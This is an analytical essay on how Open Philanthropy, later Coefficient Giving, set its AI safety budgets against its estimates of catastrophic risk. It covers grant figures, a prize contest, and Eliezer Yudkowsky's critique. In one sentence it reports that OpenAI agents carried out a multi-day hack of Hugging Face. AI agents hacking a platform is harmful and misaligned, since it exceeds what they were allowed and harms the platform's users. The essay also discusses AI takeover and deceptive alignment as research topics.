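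Before 2022 the risk estimates were modest, and technical grants even more so. That would fit a budget set by the estimated risk, but in the March letter Berger wrote that the early grants felt highly speculative and that the organisation was short of both talent and a clear strategy. In an earlier interview, *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, he said the longtermist team was "significantly underspending its budget" because it didn't know where to put the money. He was explaining why he preferred to work on global health, so the remark suited his argument. Still, a low estimate of the risk can't easily explain an unspent budget, unless it also kept promising grants below the funding bar.

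Carlsmith's risk estimate at least doubled in May 2022. Technical grants totaled about the same in 2022 as in the part of 2023 that Cotra covered. Those two years are a poor test of whether spending followed, because FTX collapsed and Open Philanthropy's assets fell. The fastest growth came later, when the wider total rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. The September announcement of that growth includes no new estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

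### The doubling in 2025

Berger's letter attributes the 2025 increase in technical grants to changes in the field. Early that year the technical team saw that more capable AI models had made experimental safety work easier to do well. The field, which had previously lacked useful lines of research, now mainly lacked money and people. The team published a detailed call for proposals, simplified approval for grants made under it, and gave away $157 million in more than 200 grants, averaging less than $800,000 each. If the wider total includes all of these grants, the team accounts for $111 million of that year's $183 million increase.

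In the earlier model, better research opportunities would raise V, the good that safety spending can do, and probably C, the amount the field can absorb. The estimated risk, p, could have stayed the same.

The budget alone can't show which of these changed. Coefficient Giving's giving to all causes grew by more than 50% in 2025, to over $1 billion. If it grew by exactly 50%, to exactly $1 billion, AI's share rose from about 25% to 35%, while spending on everything else grew by about 30%. If all causes share one budget and returns are logarithmic, AI spending divided by other spending should equal pV/W, where W is the weight on other causes. In millions of dollars, this ratio rose from 168/499 = 0.34 to 351/649 = 0.54, an increase of about 60%.

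Coefficient Giving doesn't use this formula to allocate its money. But even a funder that did could have reached the same allocation by raising p from 5% to 8%, by keeping p at 5% and deciding that safety grants had become 60% more effective, or by becoming less enthusiastic about other causes.

### The reasons given for 2026

The head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking gave shorter timelines as the first reason for going faster in 2026. Many experts had come to think that transformative AI might arrive within a few years. The grantmaker's own timelines had also shortened because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, the leading companies' revenue growth, and daily use of AI.

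The author also expected a wave of new philanthropic money and wanted organisations to start expanding before it arrived, though its size and timing were unclear.

This explanation doesn't include a probability, but that shouldn't count for much, because people who shorten their timelines often raise their estimate of the danger too and may see no need to say so.

The order of events is more informative. By March 2026 Berger had changed his mind about AI timelines. He had spent most of his career at the organisation on global health and at first doubted that AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. He had begun each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow, but fast progress now looked to him like the default. He also said that Good Ventures was eager to give faster and that the organisation was seeing more and more compelling opportunities across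 its causes.

Yet he warned in the same letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. Expanding existing grantees and creating new organisations both took grantmakers' time, and some teams would concentrate on creating organisations, which moves little money at first. That spring his colleagues sped up the approval process, and by September giving was on course to almost triple that year.

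Beliefs, money and opportunities had all shifted by March, and Berger still wasn't counting on a big rise. This is good evidence that staff time, or the way the organisation used it, was the binding constraint, but it isn't conclusive. Berger may have been cautious, and the organisation was also planning to hire about 70 people that year. AI also kept improving after March. That summer, OpenAI agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which could have alarmed any funder. The only mention of the hack in the September announcement is that Redwood's chief scientist had helped investigate it. Shorter timelines were also one reason for speeding up approvals, so a change in beliefs may have raised spending by changing how the staff worked.

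Grants to other causes also grew. Biosecurity grants from the same division rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and had passed $150 million by September 2026, growing nearly as fast as AI grants. Coefficient Giving was also giving much more to global health and farm animal welfare, and estimates of AI risk would not explain the increase for farm animals. More money and quicker decisions probably raised spending on everything. But biosecurity is an imperfect comparison because AI might help people make dangerous pathogens, so a funder more worried about AI could want to spend more on both.

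Berger also said in March that many of the organisation's best grants had been far above its bar, but that there had been nothing to fund until its staff recruited a founder or more or less incubated the grantee themselves. A higher estimate of the risk would have made these grants look even better, but they would have cleared the bar anyway. With nearly every fund's budget growing, Berger wanted staff to focus less on comparing the least valuable grants in each cause, which are the grants a change in p would affect.

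### Paying for arguments

Two funders have offered prizes for arguments that might change their beliefs. The Future Fund's 2022 competition was unusual because it specified in advance which changes in probability would matter, such as from Beckstead's 15% to 7% or 35%. FTX collapsed that November, so it is unknown whether an essay could have moved the estimate that far, or what the fund would have done if one had.

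Open Philanthropy (2022) announced a replacement before the end of the year and promised to accept work posted after 23 September. Open Philanthropy (2023) hoped that its much smaller prizes would encourage people to publish what they had begun writing for the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy received 135 entries, and *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) listed six winners.

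| Prize | Winner | Subject of the essay |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI systems are less than 1% likely to be deceptively aligned by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Estimates of AI catastrophe and takeover based on comparable cases |
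| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | Training AI to imitate people is probably existentially safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | How uncertainty about each input affects forecasts of AI risk |

Open Philanthropy considered the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk the best recent challenge to its views on AI, and gave the institute a separate $75,000 for it. It had already recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research, 28 times the contest's prize money.

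Schukraft reports no effect on grants and doesn't say whether any essay moved the judges' estimates. The judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning essays, and Schukraft could easily imagine a different panel choosing different winners. In the spring of 2024, Open Philanthropy was planning to double its spending on catastrophic risks, so if the essays had lowered anyone's estimate of the danger, spending didn't fall with it.

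### Yudkowsky's charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks Open Philanthropy's beliefs controlled its spending. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) sets out what he had been telling people in private and invites them to refute it. He believed the organisation had expected advanced AI to take more than 30 years, had put the chance of "utter AI ruin" below 10%, and had reached both views by bad reasoning.

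His examples were Cotra's 2020 timelines and Carlsmith's 5% estimate. He accused Carlsmith of the "multiple stage fallacy", in which someone splits a claim into many steps, gives each a reasonable-looking probability, and multiplies them into a misleadingly small number. Six steps at 80% each come to 26%. He recalled staff telling him that the two reports represented Open Philanthropy's view, and that MIRI's chances of getting a grant would depend on views of this kind.

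Yudkowsky wasn't impressed that staff had been free to disagree with the reports. He wanted evidence that someone with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of the risk had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He compared the organisation to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who calmly announces a 10% chance of sinking within a week, just as people start listening to someone telling them to board the lifeboats.

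Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that he thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than the figures Yudkowsky gave. He said many staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios, and many also thought them more likely than the published reports suggested. Redwood is a major Coefficient Giving grantee, so Shlegeris isn't neutral. His main evidence was Karnofsky's 2016 statement about a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, which concerns timelines. He believed the same was true of the estimated risk but acknowledged that he hadn't presented evidence for it.

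A researcher who had worked at CHAI, a centre that Open Philanthropy funded, accepted Yudkowsky's figures as a reasonable summary of Open Philanthropy's beliefs around 2020. The researcher doubted that those beliefs had much effect on technical grants, arguing that people almost always want to act on the scenarios where AI comes sooner and is more dangerous, because those are easier to influence.

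A hypothetical example shows how this could make a belief irrelevant to a choice of grant. Suppose one grant does 10 units of good if AI arrives within 15 years and none if it arrives later. Another does none if AI arrives within 15 years and only 1 unit if it arrives later, because other people would by then have had time to do most of the same work anyway.

| Chance that AI arrives within 15 years | Value of the grant for early arrival | Value of the grant for late arrival |
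|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.5 |

The grant for early arrival is the better choice whenever the chance is above one in eleven. A funder who puts the chance at 10% and a critic who puts it at 50% would therefore choose the same grant, but the critic would value it five times as highly. That difference could determine whether they thought the grant was better than saving the money. So Shlegeris and the CHAI researcher may be right about which work Open Philanthropy chose to fund, but a higher estimate might still have raised total spending if there were proposals just below the funding bar.

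Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI work from 2016 to 2022, argued that good decisions don't always need good predictions. He had thought a 10–50% chance of AGI by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action, and had spent significant time asking what to do if only ten, five or three years were left. He thought doing what people with shorter timelines wanted would often have been worse. Many of them favoured alignment research over policy work, and he remembered a fairly common feeling that a funder should try to give out as much money as possible. He didn't wish Open Philanthropy had shared that attitude, even if AGI was only a year away.

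While defending his own record, he conceded that his timelines might count as bad. He now thought transformative AI was more likely than not by about 2031. His estimate of the danger had, if anything, fallen. In 2022 he had been unsympathetic only to people who put the odds of takeover below 10% or above 90%, and he would now lower the top of that range to perhaps 50%. He had left Open Philanthropy by the time its AI spending doubled, so his views don't explain the increase, but they show how far someone's timelines can shift without their estimate of the risk rising.

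Several commenters doubted that the published reports showed what people believed at the time. The philosopher Will MacAskill had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected shorter timelines than Cotra's report gave. Another commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to the organisation, who took short timelines seriously but feared that saying so publicly would attract others to AI without convincing them of the danger. Someone who had helped build Davidson's model of AI takeoff said its basic argument was in place by December 2021, more than a year before he published it. The table above matches estimates to budgets by publication date, so its pairings could be off by a year or more.

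Yudkowsky also objected to the essay contest, saying it had been obvious in advance that all the money would go to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk, and that the truth lay in the other direction. Bias may explain this, but Schukraft doesn't say how many of the 135 entries argued for a higher risk. A funder already making every good grant it can find also has a sensible reason to be more interested in arguments for a low risk, since in the earlier model only those could change its total spending. The judges didn't give this reason.

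Yudkowsky argued that a funder that tells researchers AI is probably far off and probably won't kill everyone will get papers that agree, partly because of whom it selects and partly because researchers know who pays them. If he is right, a low estimate of the risk could cause a shortage of grantees, because people who thought the danger was extreme would doubt that the largest funder wanted their work and might not apply. But the CHAI researcher remembered someone at Open Philanthropy refusing to reveal a belief so that grantees wouldn't adopt it. Both accounts may be accurate, since they could involve different staff and different years.

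MIRI is the obvious place to look for grants limited by concern about appearances. One commenter recalled from Open Philanthropy's report on a grant to MIRI that it had considered amounts from $500,000 to $1.5 million and chosen the lowest because of the signal it would send. The commenter had also heard that academics had warned Open Philanthropy against associating with MIRI. If this is correct, concern about appearances, rather than a shortage of grantees, reduced the grant by at most $1 million.

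Muehlhauser comes closest to the counterexample that Yudkowsky asked for. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, a series of short forum posts, he wrote that since 2010 he had believed something close to Zvi's version of Yudkowsky's warning, that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions, everyone probably dies. He held this view the whole time he led Open Philanthropy's governance grantmaking and struggled to find enough good grants. Senior colleagues who had to approve his grants may have been less worried than he was, but the difficulty he described in 2021 was finding grants to send them.
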